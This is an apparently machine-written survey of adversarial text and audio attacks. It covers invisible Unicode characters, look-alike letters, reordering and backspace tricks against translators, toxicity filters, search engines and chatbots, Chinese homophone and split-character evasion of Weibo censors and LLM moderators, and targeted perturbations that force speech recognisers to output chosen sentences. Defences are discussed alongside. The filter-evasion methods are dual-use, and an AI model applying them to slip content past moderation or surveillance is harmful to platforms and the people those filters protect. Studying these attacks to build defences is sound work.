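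People recognise a letter by its shape, but a filter receives its code point, the number that represents it. Boucher's team used Google Translate to translate "paypal" into Russian and got "PayPal". When they replaced the Latin "a" with its Cyrillic look-alike, the output was "папа", which means "father". The swap changed the letter's code point from 97 to 1,072, so the word no longer matched the tokeniser's entry for it, if there was one. Google's tokeniser isn't public, but it probably broke the word into fragments, from which the model built a Russian word.

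The effect of tokenisation is easier to see with invisible characters. The team had an open-source Facebook model translate "And I think about my father" into French. With an invisible character inside "about", the translation contained "un bout", apparently because the tokeniser had split the word into "a" and "bout", which is also a French word. When an invisible character split "father" after the third letter, the French sentence was about body fat.

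### The four classes

- **Invisible characters** have no width, so fonts draw nothing for them. One of them, the zero-width space, marks a place where a line may break. Between words they add unknown tokens, and inside a word they can split it.
- **Look-alike letters**, or homoglyphs, exploit the overlap between alphabets. How well they work depends on the reader's font.
- **Reordering** exploits the control characters that let Arabic or Hebrew, which run right to left, appear in the same line as English. The stored order can then differ from the displayed order. In one test the screen showed "account 1234", but the stored digits were 4321, and so were the digits in the French translation.
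- **Deletion** exploits backspaces. The stored text contains extra letters followed by backspaces that remove them from the display. This is the hardest class to use, because most systems don't copy deleted letters to the clipboard and most web browsers show traces of them.

### The 2021 results

The team tested eight models on five tasks: translation, toxicity detection, finding names, recognising emotions, and judging whether one sentence contradicts another. Five were open-source models published by Facebook, IBM and the model-sharing site Hugging Face. The other three were the commercial services Google Translate, Microsoft's translator and Perspective.

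A search program tried random placements of up to five changes per sentence, kept the most damaging ones and recombined them. Its settings imply about 350 queries per sentence on the open models. Roadhouse, Shardlow and Williams (2024), in *MMU NLP at CheckThat! 2024*, instead attacked three misinformation classifiers by combining look-alike letters with the kind of importance ranking described in the previous section.

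A single change was enough to reduce performance significantly, and three functionally broke most of the models. BLEU scores a translation from 0 to 100 by its overlap with a reference translation. For the sentence about the father, the score fell from 100 to 19 with one invisible character, 12 with two, 2 with three and 1 with five. Average quality over 500 sentences also fell as the number of changes increased.

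Look-alikes, reordering and deletion each reduced the performance of IBM's toxicity filter, by up to 75%. Deletions cut the toxicity score of "You are a coward and a fool" from 96.8% to 8.2%. Invisible characters had no effect on this filter, or on the models for names and emotions. The researchers think the tokenisers probably discard them. This may also explain why deletion and reordering still worked. If a tokeniser discards a backspace without applying it, the extra letters stay in the text, and if it discards a direction control, the letters stay in the wrong order.

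Two results suggest that an attacker can manage with limited access to the target system. In the contradiction task, the program got the model to give the attacker's chosen answer in up to 80.0% of cases, compared with about 33% when the text was unchanged. It still succeeded in up to 79.6% of cases when it had only the model's answer and not the probabilities behind it. Someone who can find out only whether a post stays up could therefore use this method, though the hundreds of test posts needed per sentence would be conspicuous. Sentences altered to mislead Google's translator also made Microsoft's translations worse, and vice versa. A person under surveillance would need this kind of transfer between systems, but the test covered only 20 sentences.

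### Search and indexing

A search engine matches the words in a query with the words in its index, but two words that look identical don't match if their code points differ. In 2021 a Google search for "The meaning of life" returned about 990 million results, while the same phrase with 250 invisible characters returned none.

Boucher, Pajola and colleagues (2023) studied this more systematically in *Boosting Big Brother*. They altered articles from Simple English Wikipedia, then searched for the ordinary titles. They used 100 articles to test Google and Bing, and the whole site to test Elasticsearch, an open-source search engine. They also gave altered titles to Bing's chatbot, which ran on GPT-4, and to Google's Bard, and checked how many of the cited web sources changed. All figures in the table are increases over unaltered text.

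| Change | Pages hidden, Google | Pages hidden, Bing | Pages hidden, Elasticsearch | Sources changed, Bing chatbot | Sources changed, Bard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-width space | 100% | 98% | 99% | 23% | 37% |
| Zero-width non-joiner | 1% | 98% | 99% | 18% | 28% |
| Zero-width joiner | 2% | 98% | 99% | 27% | 23% |
| Look-alikes | 100% | 98% | 99% | 93% | 100% |
| Reordering | 100% | 77% | 99% | 100% | 100% |
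| Backspace | 100% | 58% | 99% | 33% | 40% |
| Delete character | 96% | 69% | 99% | 35% | 36% |

These figures are close to the maximum effect, because the researchers altered whole texts rather than a letter or two. Google evidently already handled two of the invisible characters. The chatbots performed much better on invisible characters and deletions than on look-alikes or reordering.

A dishonest company could use these characters to hide bad news in a financial filing from analysts' search tools. *Fact-Saboteurs* (2022) examines a similar attack on automated fact-checking, in which altered evidence becomes harder for the system to retrieve. An attacker can also plant pages that contain only an altered spelling of, say, a drug's name, and then spread that spelling on social media. Anyone who copies it into a search box gets the planted pages, but retyping the name brings up normal results.

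An agency that searches intercepted messages for listed words has the same weakness unless it cleans the text first. It is not publicly known whether "noisy message", the Israeli system described earlier, cleans text this way.

### Cleaning the stored text

Many programs already normalise text with a Unicode method called NFKC. It turns the wide "ａ" of Japanese typesetting into an ordinary "a", and the joined character "ﬁ" into "f" and "i". But NFKC does not stop the two simplest attacks. It leaves a Cyrillic "а" alone, because Unicode counts it as a separate letter, not a variant of the Latin one. It also leaves the zero-width space in place.

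A filter can remove invisible characters with one extra rule. Some of these characters have legitimate uses, because Persian spelling needs the zero-width non-joiner and a family emoji is several emoji held together by joiners. The filter can preserve these uses by cleaning only its own copy of a message and delivering the original. If control characters reorder or delete text, the software should apply their effects before removing them, so that its copy matches the text on the screen.

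Look-alike letters are harder to handle than invisible characters. Unicode publishes one list of characters meant to look identical and a longer one of characters that people might confuse, and a filter can use these to replace each unusual letter with a common one. Doing this to all text damages honest messages. For example, the Russian word "сор", meaning litter, would become the English word "cop". A more careful rule converts only words that mix alphabets, which leaves "сор" alone but misses an English word made entirely of Cyrillic look-alikes. The filter could also use the language of the surrounding message, but it would still make errors when people switch languages mid-sentence. The problem is much easier for English-only services than for global platforms.

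### Reading the picture instead

The 2021 paper's most general defence is to draw the text as an image, read it back with optical character recognition (OCR) and give the result to the model. In a test on the altered translation sentences, this stopped every invisible-character, reordering and deletion attack and most look-alike attacks. It also lowered translation quality on ordinary text by 6.2%, because OCR makes mistakes. The team had tuned the OCR program to the font they used for drawing, which made the test conditions favourable. A platform would have to draw and read every message, and it can't know which font each recipient's phone uses.

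OCR software can itself be misled. *Fooling OCR Systems with Adversarial Text Images* (2018) showed this by altering images of text, but someone who writes a message cannot directly control the pixels that the defender draws. In *When Vision Fails*, Boucher, Blessing and colleagues (2023) changed those pixels indirectly by adding combining marks to the text. Unicode has 256 of these marks, which add an accent or similar sign to the preceding character, and a search program can choose the ones that most confuse the image reader. IBM's toxicity filter, protected by a Microsoft OCR model, classified 88% of unaltered comments correctly. Its accuracy fell below 50% with two marks and to 32% with five. A translation model that works directly from images also lost more than half its score.

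Without OCR, simple accents did almost nothing to Detoxify, a toxicity classifier based on BERT. Seth, Stureborg and colleagues (2023) found in *Learning the Legibility of Visual Text Perturbations* that its tokeniser turned nearly all accented letters back into plain ones. An operator who adds OCR without first removing accents may therefore introduce a weakness that the old system didn't have.

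Boucher and Blessing's team recommend removing the marks before drawing the text, and say this fully stops the attack. Their published rule includes every mark they used but covers only 112 of the 256, so an operator should probably extend it. In some languages, however, the marks carry meaning. In Vietnamese, for example, "ma" means "ghost" and "má" can mean "mother". For such languages, the team suggests training the model on altered text instead.

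The OCR model itself poses a less likely risk. According to *Invisible Threats* (2023), someone who tampers with the model could make it insert invisible characters into its output, so it is worth cleaning the text again after OCR.

### How much people can still read

Accents are visible, so the attack succeeds only if people can still read the text. In *When Vision Fails*, 194 people retyped short accented sentences without the marks, and between 93% and 98% got them right. Between 80% and 99.5% correctly judged whether each of 12 accented sentences was toxic. These sentences were short, and the researchers chose them by hand.

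Seth's team ran a much larger study to find out when altered words stop being legible. They replaced letters in 7,600 English words with similar-looking characters from more than 100 scripts and collected about 30,000 judgements. Workers saw two altered versions of a word and chose the more legible one, or marked both or neither as legible. In the test set, at least two of three workers agreed in 93% of cases.

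Legibility depended on more than how many letters had changed. A model given only the share of letters replaced and the substitutes' similarity ranking predicted whether a word was legible with 68% accuracy, compared with 51% for always guessing "legible". A model given an image of the word reached 87%. These results suggest that people can read many heavily altered words, although many attack papers assume that only changes of one or two letters are safe. The study probably underestimates how much people can read, because the workers saw each word without a sentence around it.

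There is less evidence on whole comments. Kurita, Belova and Anastasopoulos (2020), in *Towards Robust Toxic Content Classification*, disguised toxic words with look-alikes, scrambled letters and misspellings, and repeated harmless phrases at the end. A BERT classifier's recall on Wikipedia comments fell from 91% to 60%. Ten people rated 200 comments, and the disguise made no statistically significant difference to their toxicity ratings. But each version got only two ratings, so the test could easily have missed a small effect.

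### Whether the 2021 results still hold

Look-alike letters still help text evade some small classifiers. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested a RoBERTa-based detector of AI-written text, which caught every sample before the researchers introduced look-alikes. With about 15 letters replaced per text, 13% of the samples evaded detection, and with about 60 replaced, 41% did. Replacing more made no further difference. The paper attributes the evasion to rare or unknown tokens. Rare tokens are the more likely cause, because RoBERTa's standard tokeniser can represent any character as a series of bytes.

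Those fragments also make the input longer. *Robust Detection of LLM-Generated Text under Contamination* (2026) used a detector that reads at most 512 tokens. Only 5.2% of clean texts exceeded that limit, but 87.3% did after heavy look-alike substitution and 99.4% after heavy use of zero-width spaces. A filter with the same limit would not read the end of such a message. Neither paper tested a toxicity filter, and the results may not apply to one, because these detectors rely on statistical patterns across the whole text.

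Larger language models often recognise the trick. *Homoglyph-based Adversarial Perturbation of Introductory Computer Science Theory Problems* (2026) reports that popular models can identify many look-alikes and restore the original character, though they missed some that people read easily, including one version of the digit 7. The researchers asked a model about the character itself, and a model might do better when given a whole sentence. *Special-Character Adversarial Attacks on Open-Source Language Model* (2025) reports vulnerability rates for open models from 4% to 92%, depending on the model and the type of attack.

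None of these studies repeats the 2021 experiment on the strongest current models. Developers can now check for the problem more easily, because garak, a security scanner for language models, includes all four classes as a standard test. My best guess is that look-alikes now do little against a capable model that reads the whole message, but still work against the cheaper classifiers and keyword searches that select which messages reach that model.

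### Who gains

Look-alike letters suit mass posting because almost all readers can still understand the text, whereas a code word loses some of them. Boucher and Shumailov's team describe a government that wants to incite violence against a minority in a language that a platform's moderators don't speak. Altered posts could defeat both the toxicity filter and the translation software that the moderators depend on.

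The method is less suitable for hiding from a state. A single rule can find a Cyrillic letter inside an English word, and such a letter, unlike a misspelling, is hard to explain as a typing error. An abuser whose post triggers that rule loses the post, but a dissident draws attention to the message she wanted to hide. Direction controls and joiners would be less conspicuous in Arabic, where they have ordinary uses. Detection is also a problem for the protective use studied in *Hijacking Text Heritage* (2026), which is to disguise a writer's style from software that identifies authors. An investigator who notices the look-alikes can convert them back and analyse the original text.

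## Chinese moderation and censorship: sound-alike and split characters

Like platforms elsewhere, Chinese platforms remove abuse, but the law also requires them to remove political speech that the state forbids. People disguise both, and written Chinese allows methods that English mostly lacks.

### Sounds, parts and missing spaces

A Chinese character usually stands for one syllable, and Mandarin has few syllables. In 2014, posts on Sina Weibo, a Chinese site similar to Twitter, contained 12,166 different characters but only 419 different syllables, ignoring tone (the pitch pattern that helps to tell words apart). With an average of 29 characters per syllable, a two-character word has roughly 840 spellings that sound about the same, though many use rare characters. Weibo users exploited this long before researchers did. "Harmonise" (和谐) became slang for censorship, and people protested by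 writing about river crabs (河蟹), a word that sounds almost the same.

Many characters also consist of visible parts. 加 ("add") is 力 ("strength") next to 口 ("mouth"). If someone types the two parts as separate characters, a reader will put them back together, but the computer receives two code points unrelated to the original one. Writers can also build the parts from Japanese or other symbols, much like the look-alike letters in the previous section.

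Chinese is also written without spaces between words. A simple keyword filter looks for a string of characters anywhere in a post, so it can match a word the writer didn't use. The name of the Nanjing Yangtze River Bridge, 南京市长江大桥, contains 市长, "mayor", because one word ends in 市 and the next begins with 长. This happens more often when the characters in a blocked string are more common.

### The Weibo experiment

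A censor can block a fixed nickname such as "river crab" by adding it to the list of banned words. *Algorithmically Bypassing Censorship on Sina Weibo with Nondeterministic Homophone Substitutions* (Hiruncharoenvate, Lin and Gilbert, 2015) presents software that tries to avoid this by choosing a new homophone each time. The researchers compared 4,441 posts that Weibo had censored with 11.7 million ordinary posts to work out which words had probably triggered the censorship. For each of these words, the program scored the possible homophones by how common their characters were and picked one at random from the top 20. It also shortened words of four or five characters, because long strings are rare in ordinary posts and a censor could block all their homophones without affecting many users.

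The team then sent 608 of the censored posts back to Weibo from 12 new accounts, once in the original wording and once with homophones, and watched each post for 48 hours.

| Outcome | Original posts | Altered posts |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | 608 | 608 |
| Appeared on the site | 552 | 576 |
| Removed individually | 31 | 177 |
| Lost when Weibo blocked or froze the account | 195 | 62 |
| Still visible after 48 hours | 326 | 337 |

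The paper stresses that, among posts Weibo removed individually, the altered ones lasted 3.9 hours on average and the originals 1.3 hours. This delay is useful for news that spreads by reposting, but the comparison includes only 31 original posts and leaves out the 195 that disappeared along with their accounts. By the end of the two days, 55% of the altered posts and 54% of the originals were still up, which was not a significant difference.

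It's also unclear how many homophones got past the automatic filter. Weibo rejected only 7 originals and 10 altered posts when they were submitted. Slightly more altered posts appeared on the site, but the paper's text and table give different figures for how many never appeared (46 and 32). If the larger figure is right, the difference could easily be due to chance. More than half of the originals survived even though Weibo had censored them before. The researchers suggest the censors cared less about accounts with no followers and about events that were months or years old.

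Three native speakers read each altered post and reported difficulty in only 3% of readings. All but three of the 608 posts made sense to at least two of their three readers. But readers worked out all of the original words in only 30% of readings, and at least half of them in 60%, although the instructions had told them to expect homophones. Someone can follow a post about an official's arrest without realising which official was arrested. Two of the three posts that confused most of their readers were about old news stories whose key names the program had replaced.

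### What it costs to block a homophone

The paper's stronger argument is that a censor who blocks a homophone also blocks every innocent post containing the same characters. Suppose a platform carries 100 million posts a day, and 2,000 of them discuss a banned subject using homophones for one banned word. The table shows what happens when the censor blocks a single homophone. All the frequencies are invented.

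| How people disguise the word | Disguised posts blocked | Innocent posts blocked | Disguised share of blocked posts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone uses the same common homophone | 2,000 | 5,000 | 29% |
| Each post uses one of 20 rare homophones | 100 | 50 | 67% |
| Each post uses one of 20 common homophones | 100 | 5,000 | 2% |

Choosing homophones at random helps users evade the censor only if the homophones are common. In the second row, the censor can block all 20 and remove only 1,000 innocent posts. In the third, blocking all 20 would remove 100,000 innocent posts to catch the 2,000 disguised ones, assuming that no post contains two of the homophones. That is 0.1% of all traffic for one banned word, and a platform may have hundreds or thousands of banned words.

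Hiruncharoenvate and colleagues estimated from their sample of ordinary posts that blocking homophones would affect an average of 47,000 innocent posts a day per banned word. For the 422 words they had identified, that comes to about 20 million posts a day, a fifth of everything people posted on Weibo. This total counts a post again for every banned word it matches, which inflates it. It may also be too low, because the paper's formula divides by the number of homophones, so 47,000 seems to be the number of posts affected by blocking only one of the 20.

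The censor could instead have people check the matches. At 50 posts a minute, one person would need more than 15 hours to check a day's 47,000 posts for a single word. Checking all 422 words would take about 6,600 hours a day, or some 830 people working eight-hour shifts.

### Sound-alike insults on RedNote

The cost argument assumes that software can't tell an innocent use of a homophone from a disguised one. Language models might be able to, because they take the rest of the sentence into account. In *Lost in Pronunciation*, Guo, He and colleagues (2025) tested this on 500 real comments from the Chinese platform RedNote, each with a word replaced by something that sounds similar. Half were offensive. The other half were harmless substitutions, which Chinese speakers also make for fun or by accident. For instance, "I'm not Miss Li" (我不李姐) means "I don't understand".

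In 352 of the comments, the replacement was another Chinese character. The rest used Latin letters, digits or a mixture. Many replacements were near-homophones, with a different tone or a similar consonant, so a program that matches only identical sounds would miss them.

None of the seven models did well. OpenAI's o3-mini had the highest F1 score, 0.672, and caught 54% of the offensive comments, while GPT-4o caught 44%. F1 is a poor measure here because half of the comments were offensive, so a filter that flagged everything would score 0.667. The models were better at avoiding false alarms. Of the 250 harmless comments, GPT-4o wrongly flagged 6 and o3-mini flagged 19.

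Replacements with other characters were by far the hardest. Qwen2.5-72B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, scored 0.574 on them and 0.891 on Latin letters. A sentence with swapped characters often still makes sense, so nothing prompts the model to look for a second meaning. One comment literally says that a building is sheltered from the wind, but it sounds like "this idiot has gone crazy". GPT-4o and a smaller Qwen model both took it as a remark about a building and explained step by step why it was harmless. Asking for such reasoning before the verdict lowered the F1 score of every model tested this way.

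Adding a transcription of how the text sounds helped the models catch more offensive comments. The transcription was in pinyin, the standard spelling of Mandarin in Latin letters, without tones. GPT-4o's detection rate rose from 44% to 50%, with at most a few extra false alarms, and a mid-sized Qwen model's rose from 52% to 58%. The gain is modest, but the method needs few resources and no list of known disguises. These models date from 2024 or early 2025, so newer ones may well do better.

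### Split characters and three ways to fail

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SinoGlyphBench*, tested newer models on changes to the shape of characters instead of their sound. They disguised 980 comments from three existing collections, including the RedNote set, in two ways: by splitting characters into Chinese parts, or by building some of the parts from look-alike symbols in other scripts. Each disguise had three versions, which altered only the words that decide whether the comment is harmful, only the other words, or both. They gave the disguised comments to 12 language models as text and, where the model accepted images, as images too.

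Across 176,916 comparisons between a disguised comment and its original, the share of harmful comments that the models missed rose by 6.1 percentage points, and the share of other comments that they wrongly flagged rose by 4.7 points. The models kept 75.7% of their correct verdicts on the originals. They also corrected some of their earlier mistakes, which offset part of the loss. The paper's figures for each label imply that overall accuracy fell only from about 50% to 45%.

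As expected, disguising the decisive words did more harm than disguising the others, and disguising both did the most. The models also differed greatly. The next table shows the share of correct verdicts that stayed correct when both kinds of words were disguised, using a smaller, more carefully balanced set of 157 comments. The models received the comments as text and were not told that words might be disguised.

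| Model | Split into Chinese parts | Parts from other scripts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 98% | 92% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 95% | 85% |
| Qwen3.6-Plus | 88% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 86% | 67% |
| GPT-5.5 | 83% | 67% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 71% | 48% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 63% | 63% |
| Intern-S1-Pro | 52% | 43% |

The problem of split characters is therefore solvable, and at least one model had nearly solved it. Warning the other models about possible disguises helped some of them, raising GPT-5.5 from 67% to 77% on the second kind, for example, but the average gains were small. Showing the comments as images helped with symbols from other scripts but made split characters slightly harder.

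To find out where the models went wrong, the researchers asked for more than a verdict. Each model had to transcribe the characters it saw, restore the message the writer intended, and then judge it. The team recorded the first step that failed:

- In 24.8% of cases, the model failed to read the visible form, so its transcription differed too much from the input.
- In 12.0%, it read the characters but failed to recover the message. In one such case GPT-5.5 restored a different phrase, lost the insult to a group of people and called the comment benign.
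- In 32.8%, it recovered the message but gave the wrong verdict.

Almost all of the remaining 30.4% passed every step. These shares depend on how strictly one compares the texts, and reading errors ranged from 17% to 34% with looser or tighter limits. The third group is also weak evidence about the effect of disguise, since the models got about half of the undisguised comments wrong too. Some of those errors are matters of opinion. Two people who independently labelled all 980 comments agreed only weakly (a kappa of 0.33, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) before the team settled the differences.

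Two human annotators identified 99% of 572 disguised characters without any context. But the researchers had already discarded the characters they found hard to recognise, and the published percentages imply that only about 30 of the 572 used symbols from other scripts. In a separate comparison, the annotators usually preferred the versions with such symbols, which are the ones that models find hardest to handle as text.

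### Language models in Chinese censorship

There is good evidence that people in China have set up language models to sort political content, but less evidence about who uses them and how well they work. In March 2025, China Media Project (2025), a research group that studies Chinese media, analysed part of a dataset found on an unsecured server linked to the search company Baidu. Each entry paired an article with an instruction for a language model to assign it to one of 38 categories, for use in "public opinion monitoring". The three top-priority categories were military matters, social developments and current affairs. The group could not confirm that Baidu had made the dataset or say whether a regulator had ordered it.

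TechCrunch's *Leaked data exposes a Chinese AI censorship machine* describes 133,000 examples fed to a language model to flag sensitive content, including a complaint about rural poverty and a plea for help against corrupt police. The two reports probably concern the same leak, so they shouldn't count as independent evidence. Neither shows that the model could recognize sensitive terms replaced with homophones.

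Ryan, Allen and colleagues (2025) wrote *The party's AI* for the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, with funding from the Human Rights Foundation, a campaign group. They found that software now does much of the work of online censorship, and that Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance sell moderation systems to smaller companies. Lists of banned words are still in use. Baidu says its system sorts posts by risk and leaves satire and coded speech to human reviewers, whose decisions then help train the model. Job advertisements from 2025 also ask reviewers to report new slang and coded political references to help with training.

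This weakens the cost argument, because the censor no longer has to choose between blocking every match and having people read them all. In the invented example, the 20 common homophones matched 102,000 posts a day, which would take a reviewer 34 hours to read. If a model with the error rates that Guo and colleagues measured for o3-mini checked them first, it would flag about 8,700 for review, or three hours of reading, but miss 900 of the 2,000 disguised posts. Those error rates come from tests on insults, and political posts could be easier or harder to recognise.

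The same model would be much less useful without the list of homophones. If it wrongly flagged 7.6% of all 100 million daily posts, as it did with the harmless RedNote comments, reviewers would face 7.6 million false alarms a day. The rate would probably be lower for ordinary posts than for wordplay, but even 0.1% would produce 100,000 false alarms. A censor therefore has good reason to run a crude filter first, then a model, then human review, and homophones can still cause problems for that filter.

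Human review was never as expensive as the 2015 paper implied, either. Ryan and colleagues found that reviewers most often earn the equivalent of $420 to $840 a month. At those wages, the 6,600 hours a day for all 422 words would cost roughly $6 million to $12 million a year, which a large platform could afford. Platforms can also make mistakes less harmful by pushing doubtful posts down the rankings instead of deleting them. An innocent user may never notice, and a dissident testing which disguises work may not notice either.

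### Dissent and abuse

An abuser needs only one person to read an insult, so even a short delay in removal is often enough. The target can usually guess a disguised word because the vocabulary of abuse is small and familiar. This also helps moderators, who can compare the sound of a suspicious phrase with a fairly stable list of insults.

Political speech has to reach many people, including some who don't yet know the story, and a random homophone for a new name could puzzle them. But a name that meant nothing last week may be banned today, and a model trained months earlier may not recognise it either. Political writers therefore probably gain most in the first hours of an event, before reviewers have updated the system, which is also when a delay in removal matters most.

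The Weibo experiment tested political posts on a real platform, but more than a decade ago. The recent studies tested abusive text on language models in the laboratory. None of this research shows how well a homophone for a banned name would evade Weibo's current software.

Any defence would affect both groups. Wang and colleagues separate three steps: reading the characters, recovering the message and judging it. Only the last depends on a view about what people should be allowed to say. If researchers train a model to detect the insult in a sentence about a building, a censor can change the instruction for the last step and use the same model to find the protest in a post about river crabs.

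## Making a speech recogniser transcribe a chosen sentence

Sound gives an attacker much more to change than text does. A ten-second recording at 16,000 samples a second consists of 160,000 numbers, and the attacker can alter each one slightly. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) altered recordings this way to make a speech recogniser output any sentence they chose. Until then, the best targeted attack on existing recordings could only produce phrases that sounded similar to the words actually spoken.

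Someone under surveillance has a reason to want control over what the recogniser transcribes, because a transcript full of random errors can look worse than what they actually said. A targeted attack could make a conversation about a protest appear in the transcript as one about the weather. It could also add a threat to the transcript of someone who never made one.

### From frames to letters

Carlini and Wagner attacked Mozilla's version of DeepSpeech, an open-source recogniser. DeepSpeech cuts the sound into 50 frames a second and, for each frame, gives a probability to every letter, the space and a "blank" symbol. To turn a sequence of symbols into text, the software merges adjacent repeats and then drops the blanks. If "–" stands for the blank, both "nno" and "n–o" become "no". The blank also makes double letters possible, since "ll" becomes "l" but "l–l" becomes "ll".

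A frame-by-frame sequence that shrinks to a given text is an alignment of that text. People stretch their words differently, so a text has many alignments, and the training recordings don't come with the exact time of each letter. Connectionist temporal classification (CTC), the training method behind DeepSpeech, gets around this by adding up the probabilities of all the alignments:

P(t | x) = Σ_π Π_i p_i(π_i)

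Here t is the text, π runs over its alignments, and p_i(π_i) is the probability that frame i contains the symbol that π puts there. Suppose a very short recording has three frames with these invented probabilities:

| Symbol | Frame 1 | Frame 2 | Frame 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| n | 0.6 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| o | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| blank | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |

Five alignments spell "no": nno, noo, no–, n–o and –no. The most likely, n–o, has a probability of 0.6 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 0.168, and the five add up to 0.519. The five alignments of "on" add up to 0.025. The CTC loss is the negative natural logarithm of this total probability, so it is 0.66 for "no" and 3.7 for "on".

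An attacker who wants the recogniser to output "on" tries to lower that 3.7. They don't need to decide which frame each letter should fall in, because every alignment counts towards the total. A real recording has far too many alignments to list, but a standard algorithm computes the total without listing them. The result changes smoothly with the sound, so a white-box attacker can lower it step by step.

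### Searching for a quiet perturbation

The perturbation δ should produce the chosen sentence t and also be hard to hear. Carlini and Wagner combined the two aims in one formula:

minimise ‖δ‖² + c · CTC-loss(x + δ, t), with the loudness of δ at most τ

The first term is the total energy of the perturbation, and the second is small when the recogniser is likely to output t. The constant c sets the balance between them. The search begins with a high loudness limit τ. Whenever it finds a perturbation that works, it lowers the limit and continues from there, until it can't find a quieter one. This takes thousands of small steps. A single-step method that fools image classifiers could garble the transcript but not produce a chosen sentence.

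In the main test, the researchers took 100 recordings from Common Voice, Mozilla's public collection of speech, and randomly picked ten wrong sentences as targets for each. They counted an attempt as a success only if the output matched the target sentence letter for letter. All the attempts succeeded, with an average distortion of −31 decibels (dB).

Decibels express ratios on a logarithmic scale, so a perturbation at L decibels relative to the speech has 10^(L/20) of its amplitude and 10^(L/10) of its power. At −31 dB, the perturbation has about 2.8% of the speech's amplitude and 0.08% of its power. Carlini and Wagner compare this to the difference between the background noise of a quiet room and a person talking. The middle 95% of results ranged from −45 dB to −15 dB. At −15 dB, the perturbation has 18% of the speech's amplitude and is easy to hear.

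| What the researchers tried | Distortion | Share of the original's amplitude |
|---|---|---|
| Chosen sentence, starting from speech | −31 dB | 2.8% |
| Same, tuned to a simpler decoder | −38 dB | 1.3% |
| Chosen text at 50 characters a second | −18 dB | 13% |
| Chosen sentence, starting from classical music | −20 dB | 10% |
| Silence, starting from speech | below −45 dB | under 0.6% |

The second row comes from an improved formula that stops optimising letters the recogniser already transcribes as intended. Its results reliably fooled only a decoder that picks the most likely alignment. A decoder that compares several alignments often produced a sentence close to the chosen one, but not identical.

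These figures compare the highest peak of the perturbation with the highest peak of the recording, which makes the perturbation look quieter than it is on average. Speech has sharp peaks and long quiet stretches, while a perturbation with a fixed limit tends to be more even. If the speech peaked 15 dB above its average level and the perturbation peaked only 5 dB above its own, a 31 dB gap between the peaks would be a 21 dB gap between the averages. Later papers mostly use the signal-to-noise ratio (SNR), which compares total energy, so their decibel figures can't be compared directly with these.

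Silence was the easiest output to force from DeepSpeech, requiring added noise with at most about a twenty-fifth of the power needed for a chosen sentence. Carlini and Wagner think this partly explains why longer recordings were easier to alter, since the attacker can suppress the sounds that don't fit and keep those that do. An empty transcript would be enough for someone who only wants privacy, although a blank transcript of a ten-minute call might attract attention.

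### Why this did not defeat surveillance

The attack needed complete access to the recogniser's internals, which someone on an intercepted call doesn't have.

The search also needed the finished recording and about an hour of computing on one graphics card, or a few minutes per recording when ten were processed together. In a conversation, the words reach the microphone before the search can begin.

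Finally, the altered file had to reach the recogniser almost unchanged. Playing it through a loudspeaker destroyed the planted sentence, and so did random noise too weak to disturb the transcription of normal speech. The researchers could make the perturbation survive random noise by making it about 10 dB louder, or ten times as powerful, and survive MP3 compression by making it about 15 dB louder.

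Someone who uploads a video to a platform is in a much better position. He has the finished recording and as much time as he likes, and the file reaches the filter digitally, though the platform will usually compress it. He mainly lacks access to the model.

### Hiding the change beneath louder sounds

Limiting a perturbation's loudness is a crude way to make it inaudible, because what people can hear depends on what else is playing. A loud tone hides quieter sounds at nearby pitches, an effect called masking. MP3 files are small partly because the format discards sounds that masking would hide.

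Schönherr, Kohls and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding*, used the same model of hearing to decide where to add the perturbation. Their program divides the recording into small cells, each covering a short time and a narrow band of frequencies, and calculates how much sound it can add to each cell before a listener would notice. At every step of the search, it allows larger changes in cells where the added sound is further below that limit. It also picks the best moment in the recording for each sound of the hidden sentence.

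The researchers attacked Kaldi, an open-source toolkit whose neural network estimates the speech sounds in each frame of audio. A separate search then finds the most likely words. Their partial analysis of an Amazon Echo's software indicated that it also used Kaldi. The attack was again white-box, and they fed the files directly to the recogniser.

The abstract reports success in up to 98% of cases and less than two minutes of computing for ten seconds of audio, but these figures come from different tests. The 98% rate was reached with up to 5,000 search steps and a perturbation allowed to exceed the hearing thresholds by as much as 40 dB, while the two-minute figure covers only 500 steps. When the perturbation was not allowed to exceed the thresholds, the success rate was still at least 91%, but many recordings needed 500 or 1,000 steps.

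The length of the recording also limited how much text could be hidden in it. The recogniser transcribed the hidden sentence best at about four speech sounds a second or fewer, while ordinary spoken English has perhaps ten or more. An attacker would therefore need a recording two or three times as long as the sentence takes to say.

The listening tests support the claim that people still understand the original words. In a soundproof room, 22 listeners typed out what they heard through headphones. Their word error rate was 12.59% on the original recordings and 12.61% on the altered ones, and nobody made out the hidden sentences. None of the listeners was a native English speaker, which helps to explain the high error rates. But when other listeners compared the altered recordings with the originals, they usually rated the altered ones as worse. Masking made the changes less noticeable, but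 some were still audible.

*Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition* (Qin, Carlini and colleagues, 2019) attacked Lingvo, a Google recogniser that doesn't use CTC. Lingvo produces its transcript one piece at a time, focusing on the relevant part of the sound at each step. The attack first found a small perturbation that worked, then adjusted it to fall beneath the masking thresholds. All 1,000 altered recordings produced the chosen sentence exactly, whereas Lingvo transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered recordings without error.

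In an online test, people heard one recording at a time and said whether it contained background noise. They reported noise in 19% of clean recordings, 23% of masked recordings and 66% of those made with Carlini and Wagner's earlier method. The difference between clean and masked recordings was not statistically significant. A reviewer who plays an intercepted recording has no original to compare it with, so this test resembles that situation more closely than a side-by-side comparison would.

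### Surviving a room

Qin's team also tried to make the attack work despite echoes. A room adds delayed copies of a sound to the original, in a pattern that depends on the walls and on where the loudspeaker and microphone are. The team simulated many random rooms and searched for a perturbation with a low average loss across all of them, so the attacker needs to know only roughly what kind of room to expect. They then tested the results in 100 simulated rooms that the search hadn't used.

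| Recording | Chosen sentence obtained in simulated rooms | People who heard noise |
|---|---|---|
| Carlini and Wagner's method | 0% | 66% |
| Masked only | 0% | 23% |
| Built for rooms | 63% to 65% | 100% |
| Built for rooms and masked | 50% | 83% |

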